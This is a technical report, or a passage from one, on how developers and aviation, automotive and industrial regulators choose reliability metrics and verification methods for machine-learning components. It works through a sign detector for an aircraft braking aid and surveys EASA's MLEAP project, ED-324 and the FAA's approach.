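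Comparisons of models have the same problem. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ranked 326 image classifiers on nine dimensions. Their score is a weighted average of how many standard deviations a model lies above or below the typical model on each dimension. The top-ranked model kept only 21 per cent of its accuracy on deliberately altered images, and the runner-up kept 24 per cent. A requirement to keep at least a quarter would remove both and put the third-ranked model, which kept 28 per cent, first.

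### Where the criteria conflict

Stronger guarantees are available mainly for smaller models. The 2025 verification competition included a set of problems on object detection, the kind of task the braking aid performs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers of these problems replaced the main part of a standard detector, YOLOv2, with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. A colour image of that size has about 8,000 values, compared with 1.2 million for one of 640 by 640 pixels.

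Verifiers that give weaker guarantees can be applied to more networks. NNV, one verifier in the competition, can use conformal prediction to handle larger networks, but the guarantees are then only probabilistic. Another, SobolBox, needs no access to the network's internals. It samples inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It gave 55 wrong or unsupported answers, the most of any entrant. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors, the number rose to 437.

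*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance, which found that none was both complete and scalable. The 2026 competition results for ACAS Xu suggest that this finding is now too pessimistic for small networks with few inputs. It still seems fair for large camera-based networks.

Covering more of the operational design domain requires more data. Supporting the braking aid's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 approaches without a miss. Dividing them equally among ten kinds of weather leaves 1,500 for each, which supports a limit of only 2 × 10⁻³. Supporting the original limit for each kind would take about 150,000 approaches in total.

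A more precise estimate also takes more data. Pai calculates the number of independent images needed to measure the detector's error rate as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between the miss rates of 0.1 in testing and 0.124 in use, and δ at 0.001. The result is 26,393 images, and halving ε would quadruple it. The formula makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, so Pai calls it pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative. For a miss rate of 0.1, that gives about 6,800 images.

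Richer uncertainty estimates need more passes, which makes the deadline harder to meet, although the last few passes may add little. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) found that an ensemble of five image classifiers was not much better than one of four. At 15 milliseconds a pass, using four classifiers instead of five would reduce the total from 75 to 60 milliseconds.

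Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with less computation, because it needs no extra passes through the network. The developer divides the network's scores by a constant, T, before converting them to probabilities. If the scores are 3 for "sign" and 0 for "no sign", the network's confidence in "sign" is 95 per cent without scaling and 82 per cent with T = 2. The answer stays the same, so the technique cannot correct an error. Corso and colleagues found that it generally improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, but did little to help detect unfamiliar inputs.

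### Whether a cheap metric can replace an expensive one

An applicant could avoid some of these conflicts if an easily measured metric predicted one harder to measure. Corso and colleagues tested this in the CSET-funded study of animal, land-use and cancer images, using 234 existing models and 287 they trained themselves.

| Metric | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of right answers on new data from the same conditions as the training data |
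| Robustness to changed conditions | Share of that accuracy kept, averaged over two real changes, such as a new hospital, and one artificial change |
| Adversarial robustness | Share of accuracy kept under four attacks that alter each pixel value by at most 3 levels in 255 |
| Calibration | Average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | How well four detection methods distinguish the task's images from images of other kinds |

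A training method that improves two metrics would make them look related. To remove this effect, the researchers sorted the models into seven groups by training approach and compared each model with its group's average. R² was then below 0.2 for most pairs of metrics. R² is the share of the variation in one metric that is explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. At an R² of 0.2, knowing the metric that is easier to measure reduces the typical error in predicting the harder one by only 11 per cent.

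There were some exceptions. Models that kept more of their accuracy in changed conditions were also better calibrated in all three tasks. This effect came mainly from models pretrained on other data. More accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attacks. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy in changed conditions well for the animal and land-use tasks, where the relationship was roughly linear, but much less well for the cancer task, where the images came from different hospitals. An applicant would have to collect data from the changed conditions to find out which case applies, and could then measure accuracy on that data directly instead of estimating it from ordinary accuracy.

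CSET concluded that standards bodies would be mistaken to create a single specification or test for reliability. It recommends deciding which aspects of reliability matter for each use and how to test them. It also warns that improving the measured metrics may leave unmeasured ones, including real-world performance, unchanged.

CSET's summary overstates one finding when it reports that adding edited copies of images to the training data did not clearly improve calibration. In the paper, the best models trained this way improved on every metric for the animal task, most of all on calibration. Ensembles also improved every metric except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Some techniques therefore help broadly, but this does not undermine CSET's recommendation, because a model's result on one metric is still a poor guide to its results on the others.

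Hesse and colleagues found more agreement between metrics. Among their 326 models, the more accurate ones also tended to be more robust to attacks and to new kinds of images, and their accuracy varied less between classes. They probably found more agreement because they compared all the models together, so the benefits of better training and more data appear as correlations between metrics. Accuracy may therefore help in choosing between very different networks, but much less in choosing between versions that a supplier trained in the same way.

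The same study also found no significant relationship between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions such as compression or changes in contrast. In a comparison of 19 network designs, a long training recipe raised average accuracy only from 79 to 80 per cent. The share of accuracy kept under attack rose from 12 to 47 per cent, while the share kept under corruptions fell from 50 to 6 per cent. An applicant who tested with a quick attack instead of corrupted images would have chosen the network that was much less robust to corruptions.

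*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) uses "robustness" differently, to mean how little a model's results vary across 100 training runs from different random starting points. It found no significant correlation between this kind of robustness and accuracy in 28 image-classification cases. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to assume that a supplier with an accurate network will get an equally good one from the next training run.

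Metrics that take little effort to measure are still useful for rejecting networks early. If a detector misses too many signs in clear images, developers can reject it without testing it in fog.

### From requirements to methods: a construction-vehicle detector

A Swiss certification project applies several of these criteria explicitly. *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems* (Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX are developing. The scheme starts with objectives, gives each one means of compliance, such as a metric, a process or a document, and then links these means to technical methods. The first version has 44 objectives and 156 means of compliance for reliability.

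The team found more than 55 metrics and 95 methods in the literature and kept 35 metrics and 50 methods for trials. It chose them by relevance to the intended applications, execution time, information needed and computing resources required. The paper doesn't name the rejected candidates or give cut-offs, so another assessor could not repeat the selection or tell whether it relied on elimination or scoring.

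Billeter and colleagues demonstrate two objectives on a detector that finds seven kinds of vehicle in 12,963 images of construction sites. For the first objective, defining metrics for normal conditions, they chose precision, recall and two versions of average precision, and set a target of more than 90 per cent precision, averaged over the classes. They call this target arbitrary because they aimed to demonstrate the assessment, not to build the best detector. The table shows the results on the test set.

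| Vehicle | Labelled examples in the whole dataset | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 3,470 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Loader | 2,799 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Excavator | 3,793 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Roller | 2,843 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Mobile crane | 456 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Bulldozer | 918 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Grader | 787 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The team trained the model until it met the target on the validation data, but its average precision on the test set was only 87 per cent. Even meeting the target would have been weak evidence about missed vehicles, because precision measures false detections. The detector missed 41 per cent of mobile cranes and 38 per cent of dump trucks. The test set contained only about 23 cranes, so their recall is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. But dump trucks are the second most common class, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain their low recall.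 Averaging over classes is itself a form of scoring, because good results on loaders can offset poor ones on cranes.

The figures for average precision are not reliable. One version counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 50 per cent, and the other averages over stricter limits up to 95 per cent. The stricter version should never give a higher figure than the other, but it does for six of the seven classes.

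The second objective is to measure how well the tests cover the operational design domain. The team linked each condition in the domain to a simulated change. The changes included eight camera and lighting effects, such as blur and noise, and five kinds of weather or airborne particles, such as fog and dust, at five levels each. Performance fell significantly, especially when the team combined several changes. The team left setting target ranges for these results as the next step. In a real certification, setting targets after testing would allow the applicant to fit them to the results, which ISO's draft robustness standard tries to prevent.

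Testing time also grows quickly as more combinations of changes are covered. If all 13 changes had five levels, testing them one at a time on the 650 or so test images would take about 7 minutes at 100 images a second. Testing every pair would take 3.5 hours, and every group of three 2.7 days. Testing this many combinations is practical in simulation, but not if someone has to photograph each one on a real site.

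### A selection for the sign detector

The braking aid may fail to confirm at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. Suppose its developer buys the detector from a supplier and has to choose metrics and methods under these conditions:

- **Deadline:** 100 milliseconds per image. Each pass through the network takes at most 15 milliseconds and all other processing takes 20.
- **Computing budget:** 48 hours on a computer that processes 100 images a second, or about 17 million images.
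- **Access:** black-box. The developer sees the answers and confidence scores, but not the weights or training data.
- **Data:** 15,000 independent, labelled approaches to signs, with 12 images each, recorded during ordinary taxiing.

The developer starts with 16 candidates, 11 for use before deployment and five runtime monitors.

| Step | Candidates that fall | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | F1 | Mixes missed signs with false alerts |
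| Relevance | Separability, curvature | ISO's draft recommends them only for comparing models |
| Relevance | Models of failures over time | Describe a product under repair, not a frozen network |
| Deadline | Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | Takes 450 ms |
| Information | Formal proof, gradient-based attacks | Need the weights |
| Information | Distance from the training data | Needs the network's activations and the training data |
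| Information | Ensemble | The supplier delivers only one network |
| Computing budget | Probability of a violation under random noise | 30,000 versions of each of 1,000 images would take 83 hours |

Testing only 100 images for noise would fit the budget, but even if all of them passed, this would show only that fewer than about 3 per cent of images fail. The developer could also imitate a gradient-based attack by estimating gradients from the confidence scores, but a 40-step attack would take about 17 hours per image.

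Six candidates survive:

- the share of signs that the component fails to confirm
- the miss rate per image
- the performance drop in simulated weather
- the mirror-image test
- output entropy
- conformal prediction

The first four would take about 13.5 hours of computing, mostly for 25 simulated weather conditions. The share of unconfirmed signs is the only one that tests the safety objective directly, and the component must confirm every sign on all 15,000 approaches. The per-image miss rate is a useful check, but the recordings can't satisfy Pai's formula because images from the same approach are not independent, which leaves at most 15,000 independent images, not 26,393. The recordings are enough for the normal approximation.

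The surviving methods leave several things unproved:

- **False alerts:** every recorded approach has a sign, so the tests do not measure how often the aid reports a sign that isn't there.
- **Rare conditions:** if low sun occurs on 1 per cent of approaches, the recordings include 150 of them. No misses among these would show only that the aid misses fewer than 2 per cent of signs in low sun, a hundred times the overall limit.
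- **Real bad weather:** a small performance drop in simulated fog may not carry over to real fog.
- **Deliberate changes:** none of the tests searches for the alteration most likely to hide a sign.

Pai suggests counting failures on unusual or altered inputs toward the same 0.124 limit on the detector's error rate, instead of giving robustness a separate metric. How much of the limit to allow for these failures is still open.

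### The same selection with access to the weights

If the supplier discloses the weights and everything else stays the same, formal proof and gradient-based attacks pass the information step. The distance monitor still lacks the training data, the ensemble still lacks the other four networks, and dropout still misses the deadline.

Gradient-based attacks also fit the computing budget. Attacking one image from each approach in 40 steps, each taking about as long as three runs of the network, would add five hours. That leaves time for about 1,000 formal proofs at 100 seconds each. Even if every proof succeeded, the results would show only that fewer than 0.3 per cent of images lack a proof, and each proof would cover only tiny changes to its image. The computing step therefore eliminates formal proof and leaves seven candidates.

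The attacks provide some evidence about deliberate changes to pixels, but none about a sticker on the sign, false alerts, low sun or real fog. The results of Hesse and colleagues are a reason not to treat the attacks as evidence about bad weather. This developer would probably learn more from recordings of taxiing without signs and of approaches in low sun than from the weights.

A stricter safety objective would change the selection much more. If a missed alert were a major failure, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, and the developer would need about 1.5 million approaches without a miss. The ten aircraft in the earlier example would take about 100 years to record them. This lack of data would rule out the share of unconfirmed signs as a metric, and none of the other candidates could replace it. Scoring would still select one of them, whereas elimination would show that the developer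 has to change the system. For example, the developer could add an independent way to detect the restricted area, so that the failure rate allowed for the camera becomes high enough to test.

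## How aviation bodies narrow the list of methods

In the worked example, the braking aid's developer chose methods that fit its deadline, data and computing budget. Aviation authorities leave much of this choice to applicants. EASA sets objectives for everyone and lets the applicant propose the metrics, while the FAA agrees on the evidence project by project. Neither authority has finished its rules. MLEAP, a research project that EASA managed, is probably the best-documented attempt to compare methods.

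### The W-shaped process

Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. Going down the left side, they divide the system's requirements among its parts. Going up the right side, they check each part and then the whole system against those requirements. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, which turns the V into a W. The final report of MLEAP, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes ordinary development assurance as continuing at system level, with the new steps below it. For the sign detector, these would run roughly as follows:

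1. Give the learned component its requirements, such as missing at most 12.4 per cent of images.
2. Collect and prepare the data, and check their quality and volume.
3. Plan the learning process and train the model.
4. Verify the trained model on data it has not seen.
5. Convert it into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft, then verify and integrate that version.
6. Independently check the data and the verification of the learning process.

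EASA calls the whole effort learning assurance. It is meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required, generalizes to new data and is robust.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned parts only if they are not at assurance levels A or B and developers train them by supervised learning (from labelled examples) before the system enters operation. The braking aid's alert would qualify because its failure would be minor, which corresponds to level D. A failure of Dalla Corte's runway aid would be major, which corresponds to level C. A network whose error could be catastrophic would not qualify, however good its test results. An applicant also cannot ask for a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

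### Objectives that leave the metric open

EASA numbers its objectives, using the prefix LM for learning management and DM for data management. The table lists the objectives most relevant to metrics and methods, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them. The last column is an inference from the wording of each objective.

| Objective | What EASA asks for | What the applicant has to choose |
|---|---|---|
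| LM-02 and LM-05 | Suitable performance metrics, and validation on independent data that reflect operation | The metrics, their targets and the test data |
| LM-03 | A description of the training environment, and its qualification if the applicant relies on it as evidence | Whether to rely on it |
| LM-04 | Quantifiable generalisation bounds | The kind of bound |
| LM-06 | Evidence that converting the model for the aircraft does not degrade its behaviour | How to measure degradation |
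| DM-07 and DM-08 | Defined requirements for data quality, and checks against them | Measures of completeness, accuracy and correct labelling |

An applicant could meet LM-02 with a poor metric. For example, per-image recall is a performance metric that the applicant can validate on independent data, but a detector with a recall of 0.9 may still miss far too many signs if its errors occur in consecutive images. EASA's separate request that metrics support the safety assessment should prevent this, because meeting it requires a derivation such as Pai's.

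*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) criticises the concept paper for outlining advanced methods without detailed guidance on how to satisfy the objectives. The lack of detail has an advantage, since a fixed list of metrics for cameras would be of little use for speech or tables of numbers. But two applicants with similar products may then submit evidence that isn't comparable.

### How MLEAP narrowed the methods

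EASA commissioned the two-year MLEAP project to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance (EASA, 2024). The project examined whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it is robust. EU research funds paid for the project, and the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not EASA's.

Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis carried out the MLEAP project. Numalis sells a formal verification tool for neural networks and has an editing role in the ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness, so it has a commercial interest in the project's conclusions about robustness methods. Airbus, which supplied some of the data and models, is a likely applicant. Because Numalis worked on both, agreement between MLEAP and ISO/IEC 24029 is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, though neither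 company's interest makes the findings wrong.

The narrowing is clearest in the work on data. A dataset is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if each condition appears about as often as in operation. These two properties can conflict. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of taxiing, a representative set of 5,000 images has only 50 in low sun. Adding 450 more would test low sun much better, but low sun would then make up about 9 per cent of the set, which would no longer be representative.

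The consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It sorted them into three groups: technical requirements that shape the operational design domain, development processes, and other requirements on data quality. It used these factors to organise more than 80 references, from academic methods to industrial tools. From these it drew up a selection grid of the methods it considered applicable within the project, and tested as many as it could in three stages:

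1. On a small "toy" dataset, the team learned to use each tool or checked that it had programmed the method correctly.
2. On larger datasets for tasks like the aviation ones, the team checked whether the methods still worked at scale and how they could complement each other. It chose datasets it knew well, so that it could judge whether the results made sense.
3. On three aviation uses, the team checked what the methods revealed about realistic data.

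This order saves effort because a method that fails on a toy dataset is never tried on the aviation data, which are harder to obtain. It also resembles the elimination described earlier, because the second stage tests a method's computing demands and the third tests whether it can use the kind of data applicants have. Execution time in operation doesn't matter for these methods because they examine data before deployment.

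The tests eliminated few methods. They gave results for images and tables of numbers, but the results for speech embeddings (the lists of numbers a network uses to represent speech) were not helpful. No method measured completeness or representativeness directly, mostly because the methods were designed for other purposes. None could isolate the effect of even some of the 15 factors, and an expert had to interpret every result. The consortium concluded that no single method or tool was enough.

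MLEAP therefore shifted from choosing one method to combining several. Its report to EASA recommends that the developer use the operational design domain to specify what the dataset must contain before collecting data, then use the trained model's behaviour to find where the data need adjusting. For the braking aid, the domain might require 500 images taken in low sun. If the trained network then missed many signs in rain, the developer would collect more images taken in rain.

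This advice is useful for building a dataset, but it doesn't give an assessor a number to check. The report describes its grid as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant who used methods from the grid could give an authority good reasons for choosing them, but would have no presumption of compliance.

### The targets in the three aviation uses

The three uses came with performance targets, which show how hard it is to choose a metric even for specialists.

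| Use | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | Speech | Word error rate of 10 per cent |
| Finding damage, such as dents and lightning strikes, on aircraft in service | Images | 95 per cent accuracy |
| ACAS Xu, which avoids collisions between drones and other aircraft | Tables of numbers | Complete agreement with existing lookup tables |

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a system leaves out "to" from the ten-word instruction "turn left heading two seven zero, descend to four thousand", the word error rate is 10 per cent. Writing "right" instead of "left" gives the same rate, but the aircraft may turn the wrong way. If each word had an independent 10 per cent chance of error, only 35 per cent of ten-word instructions would be entirely correct. A safety assessment would need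 to measure the share of instructions whose meaning changes.

The damage target has a similar weakness if accuracy means the share of images classified correctly. If only 2 in 100 images showed damage, a system that never reported damage would be 98 per cent accurate. The project's stated purpose was to detect all or most of the damage, which recall measures directly.

The ACAS Xu target is the easiest to connect to safety because the tables already define the right advice. A developer can compare the model's advice with every table entry and count the disagreements, as researchers at the German Aerospace Center did before storing corrections for those entries.

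MLEAP also found that different bodies define robustness differently. EASA's guidance includes unusual cases, inputs from outside the expected range and deliberate attacks, while ISO/IEC documents may define its scope differently. The report sorts changes to an image into five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For the sign detector, noise changes pixels, a bent sign changes an object, and a van parked in front of the sign changes the scene. A van that drives past during the approach and hides the sign for several consecutive images changes the scenario. A test that adds noise to single images covers only the pixel level.

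### What a generalisation bound can establish

Objective LM-04 asks for generalisation bounds. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model may do in operation than on the data its developers have. One of the simplest applies when training could have produced any of N different networks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error in use ≤ error on training data + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

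where n is the number of training examples. The square root is an allowance for networks that fit the training data by luck. The more networks training could have produced, the likelier it is that one of them did so. The formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same conditions as operation.

If a network has k parameters of 32 bits each, N is 2^(32k), so ln N is about 22k. The table gives the resulting allowance for δ = 0.01.

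| Parameters | Allowance with 1 million examples | Examples needed for an allowance of 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 percentage points | 4.4 million |
| 13,000 (an ACAS Xu network) | 38 percentage points | 58 million |
| 3 million (a small image classifier) | 577 percentage points | 13 billion |

For the smallest network, the bound is loose but does limit the error. For the image classifier, it is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent, the highest possible error rate. Deep networks still often do well on new data, so counting parameters greatly overstates the risk.

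Researchers have therefore devised many other bounds. The consortium reviewed them and updated a classification that EASA had begun in an earlier project. Some bounds replace the number of parameters with a norm, a measure of how large the weights are. MLEAP warns that some of these measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who used one to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that does worse on new data.

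The consortium lists other common mistakes that harm performance, including unsuitable training objectives, badly divided data, models that are too simple or too complex, and inappropriate evaluation metrics.

A test set that played no part in training gives a much tighter bound. The network is then fixed before anyone looks at the test data, so N is 1 and the formula becomes

error in use ≤ error on test data + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)].

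This is a one-sided version of the formula Pai uses to decide how many images to test. With 10,000 independent images and δ = 0.01, the allowance is 1.5 percentage points, regardless of how many parameters the network has. If the developer used the same images to choose the best of 1,000 finished networks, N would be 1,000 and the allowance 2.4 points. Reusing a test set is therefore tolerable as long as the developer counts every version tried and doesn't use the results to train new ones.

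Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet LM-04 by combining extensive testing with theoretical analysis. For a deep network, testing will probably provide most of the evidence. Even the test-set bound suits frequent errors better than rare ones. It could support the sign detector's limit of 12.4 per cent of images, but reducing the allowance to the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign would take about 58 million approaches. For the same 99 per cent confidence, the binomial rule from the discussion of computing requirements needs about 23,000 approaches without a miss.

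### EASA's rulemaking

EASA published its concept papers as guidance while it prepared rules. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, amended the Basic Regulation for aviation so that EASA's rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA is doing this in rulemaking task RMT.0742, which uses MLEAP's findings as one of its inputs.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers EASA's Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with people as a team. The braking aid's alert would be Level 1 because the pilot decides what to do.

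Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA completes both, it handles each application individually, through special conditions and documents called certification review items that draw on the concept paper. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

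In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. A Level 3 system can't rely on a pilot as its main safeguard the way the braking aid does, so its developers will often face stricter safety objectives and need far more test data.

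In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) calls proportionality a cornerstone of its framework, meaning that the amount of evidence should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. The principle also applies to AI tools that companies use in their own safety work, which may need qualification, the formal process of showing that a tool is fit for its purpose. If an AI tool labels the recordings of 15,000 approaches and people independently check every label, the tool may not need qualification. If nobody checks the labels, it does, because when the tool fails to label a sign, the detector's failure to spot that sign could go unnoticed.

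### What ED-324/ARP6983 prescribes

EASA and the FAA can recognise an industry standard as a way to comply, as they did with DO-178C. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues expect ED-324/ARP6983, the joint draft from EUROCAE and SAE International, to gain this status in Europe.

The standard's target date has slipped from 31 December 2025, as listed on an older version of EUROCAE's committee page, to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE also plans three accompanying reports, covering supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning. These aren't due until mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to apply the standard without the use cases.

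The title has also changed. When the committee invited outside comments in August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the text a "Process Standard" for products that implement AI. The new title refers to "Development and Assurance considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning, a narrower subject that fits the content better. DO-178C also has "considerations" in its title, so the word does not necessarily mean a weaker document.

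According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft adds a development life cycle for the learned component between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. In this life cycle, developers have to:

- define the component's requirements and architecture
- manage the data, including quality criteria and the division into training, validation and test sets
- design, train and optimise the model
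- validate the requirements, meaning check that they are correct, complete and suitable
- verify that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet the requirements

The developer must first show that the trained model keeps its performance when it is moved to its final architecture. Checking each software or hardware item separately can't establish this, because a model split between two items may behave differently from the trained one even if each item is correct. DO-178C and the hardware standard DO-254 then apply unchanged to the software and hardware that run the model.

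The draft thus prescribes steps and outputs but appears to leave the metrics, thresholds and verification methods to the applicant, as DO-178C leaves the content of a program's requirements to its developers. An applicant following the draft would have to check the sign detector against its requirements but could still write those requirements in terms of F1.

The first version covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. To recognise the text, EASA requires it to apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover the component from end to end, and reflect practices from a range of real projects. EASA is also concerned that the standard may arrive too late for its rulemaking.

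### The American approach

The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. At meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects each applicant to turn them into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column of the table gives example metrics for the sign detector, which do not come from the FAA.

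| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible metric for the sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data | Share of right answers on those data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain | Signs confirmed by day, and false alerts at night if night is outside the domain |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of the error in prediction | Miss rate on new images |
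| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the outputs are | Confidence interval for the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Share of answers that change when noise is added |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Share of combinations of light and weather with enough images |

"Precision" here is not the classification metric of the same name. An applicant who took one for the other would report the wrong number.

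The six characteristics are closer to a list of metrics than anything in the descriptions of ED-324, but they don't include failure of the whole system. The applicant still has to work out how to convert an expected error per image into a probability of missing a sign.

Both authorities have a point, and whose point matters more depends on how rare the failure must be. The braking aid's limit is high enough to test with 15,000 approaches, so measuring the finished component gives better evidence than a record of how its developers worked. If the limit were one sign in a billion, no test could confirm it, and the authority would have to rely partly on a disciplined process and independent safeguards.

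In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to use existing certification processes wherever they are adequate and to start with narrow, low-criticality functions. It will first consider models that do not learn during operation. When a project raises novel questions, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to settle how the project can comply.

The avionics company Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out the means of compliance, but this approval does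 not itself certify the product. Darren Cofer, one of the three writers who describe the case, works for Collins.

This case is well suited to testing because the original algorithm can supply the right answer for almost any input. Collins should therefore be able to produce as many labelled tests as its computers can process. The braking aid's developer has no such reference, so somebody has to record and label every approach.

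An applicant who wants both EU and US approval may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing EU-US agreement on recognising each other's findings. They advise companies to prepare for the stricter requirement in each case until the authorities converge.

### Two trial assessments

Academic teams have applied these approaches to complete systems. Sridhar and colleagues assessed Air Sight, the vehicle detector for surveillance aircraft, using their own certification process, which borrows EASA's levels of autonomy. Air Sight's total score was 74.7, and the findings behind it show which requirements were easy to meet.

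| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Precision, recall, average precision and accuracy | Met the requirements, although some classes did worse than others |
| Version control of the model and data | In place for major changes |
| Noise and changing surroundings | Performance fell |
| Description of the data | Some records lacked details of light or weather |
| Use by operators | Operators had difficulty interpreting outputs in complex, fast-changing situations |
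| Monitoring after certification | Vehicles or conditions appeared that the training data did not represent |
| Updates after certification | No structured process |

Air Sight met the requirements for average performance but had trouble with almost all those that depend on conditions. Verification still scored 90 out of 100. A separate limit for noisy images, like the one in ISO's rule on performance drops, would have made the loss of performance a clear pass or fail. The missing details of light and weather are more serious than they look, because without them nobody can calculate an error rate for each condition.

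Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's concept paper to ADIMA, a system they developed at the University of Stuttgart. ADIMA identifies devices plugged into an aircraft's shared computer by measuring how voltage varies with current. One network compresses the measured curve and reconstructs it. If the reconstruction differs greatly from the measured curve, ADIMA rejects the device as unfamiliar. Otherwise, a second network classifies the device. In the trial, the devices were coloured LEDs for cabin lighting (level D) and emergency lighting (level A).

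The safety assessment found that wrong identifications differ greatly in severity. The last column adds the usual limits for each severity.

| Mistake | Possible effect | Severity | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong colour of LED | Inconvenience | No safety effect | None |
| Healthy LED taken for a broken one | Early maintenance | Minor | 10⁻³ |
| Broken LED taken for a healthy one | The light stays dark without the system noticing | Major | 10⁻⁵ |
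| Another device taken for an LED | Fire | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |

Classification accuracy would count all four mistakes equally, although the limits for the last three differ by a factor of up to a million, so ADIMA needs a separate metric for each. Testing can't realistically show that the system meets the strictest limit, and Luettig and colleagues conclude that the system's architecture has to provide additional protection. For emergency lighting, they call for redundant parts of different design, so that one fault can't disable them all. That use would also fall outside what EASA will accept at first and outside the first version of ED-324.

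The team reports that ADIMA complied with EASA's development process and met key objectives. Many other objectives did not apply, because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people and ADIMA works alone.

The team then assessed ADIMA against the Overarching Properties, a framework that came out of an initiative sponsored by the FAA. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, notes that the report presenting it is not official guidance. It asks an applicant to argue for three properties:

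- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the definition requires in foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing in the system beyond the defined behaviour has an unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each argument into smaller ones until evidence can support every step. Doing this for ADIMA exposed several defeaters (reasons an argument may not hold) in its machine learning. ADIMA had met key objectives of EASA's process, so meeting them did not mean that its safety case was complete.

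## How industrial, automotive and cross-sector standards choose

Carmakers and factory robot manufacturers often have to choose metrics alone, unlike aviation applicants, so they rely more on the standards for guidance. Some standards rank verification techniques by how dangerous a failure would be, and others first sort AI technologies into classes. A third group calls for a written argument from the developer, and one draft guide adapts the process to the developer's resources.

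### Ranking techniques by integrity level

IEC 61508 is a basic standard for functional safety across industries, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on safety-related systems, such as a machine's emergency stop, working correctly.

The standard grades each safety function from safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Each level limits dangerous failures per use for functions that have to act less than once a year, and per hour for those that act more often or continuously, such as a camera that detects people near a robot. The table also lists how much failure-free testing would support each limit with 95 per cent confidence.

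| Level | Limit per use | Tests without a failure | Limit per hour | Running time without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 29 | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 299 | 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A developer could test a rarely used function even at SIL 4, but testing the robot's camera at just SIL 1 would require 34 robots to run for a year without a dangerous failure.

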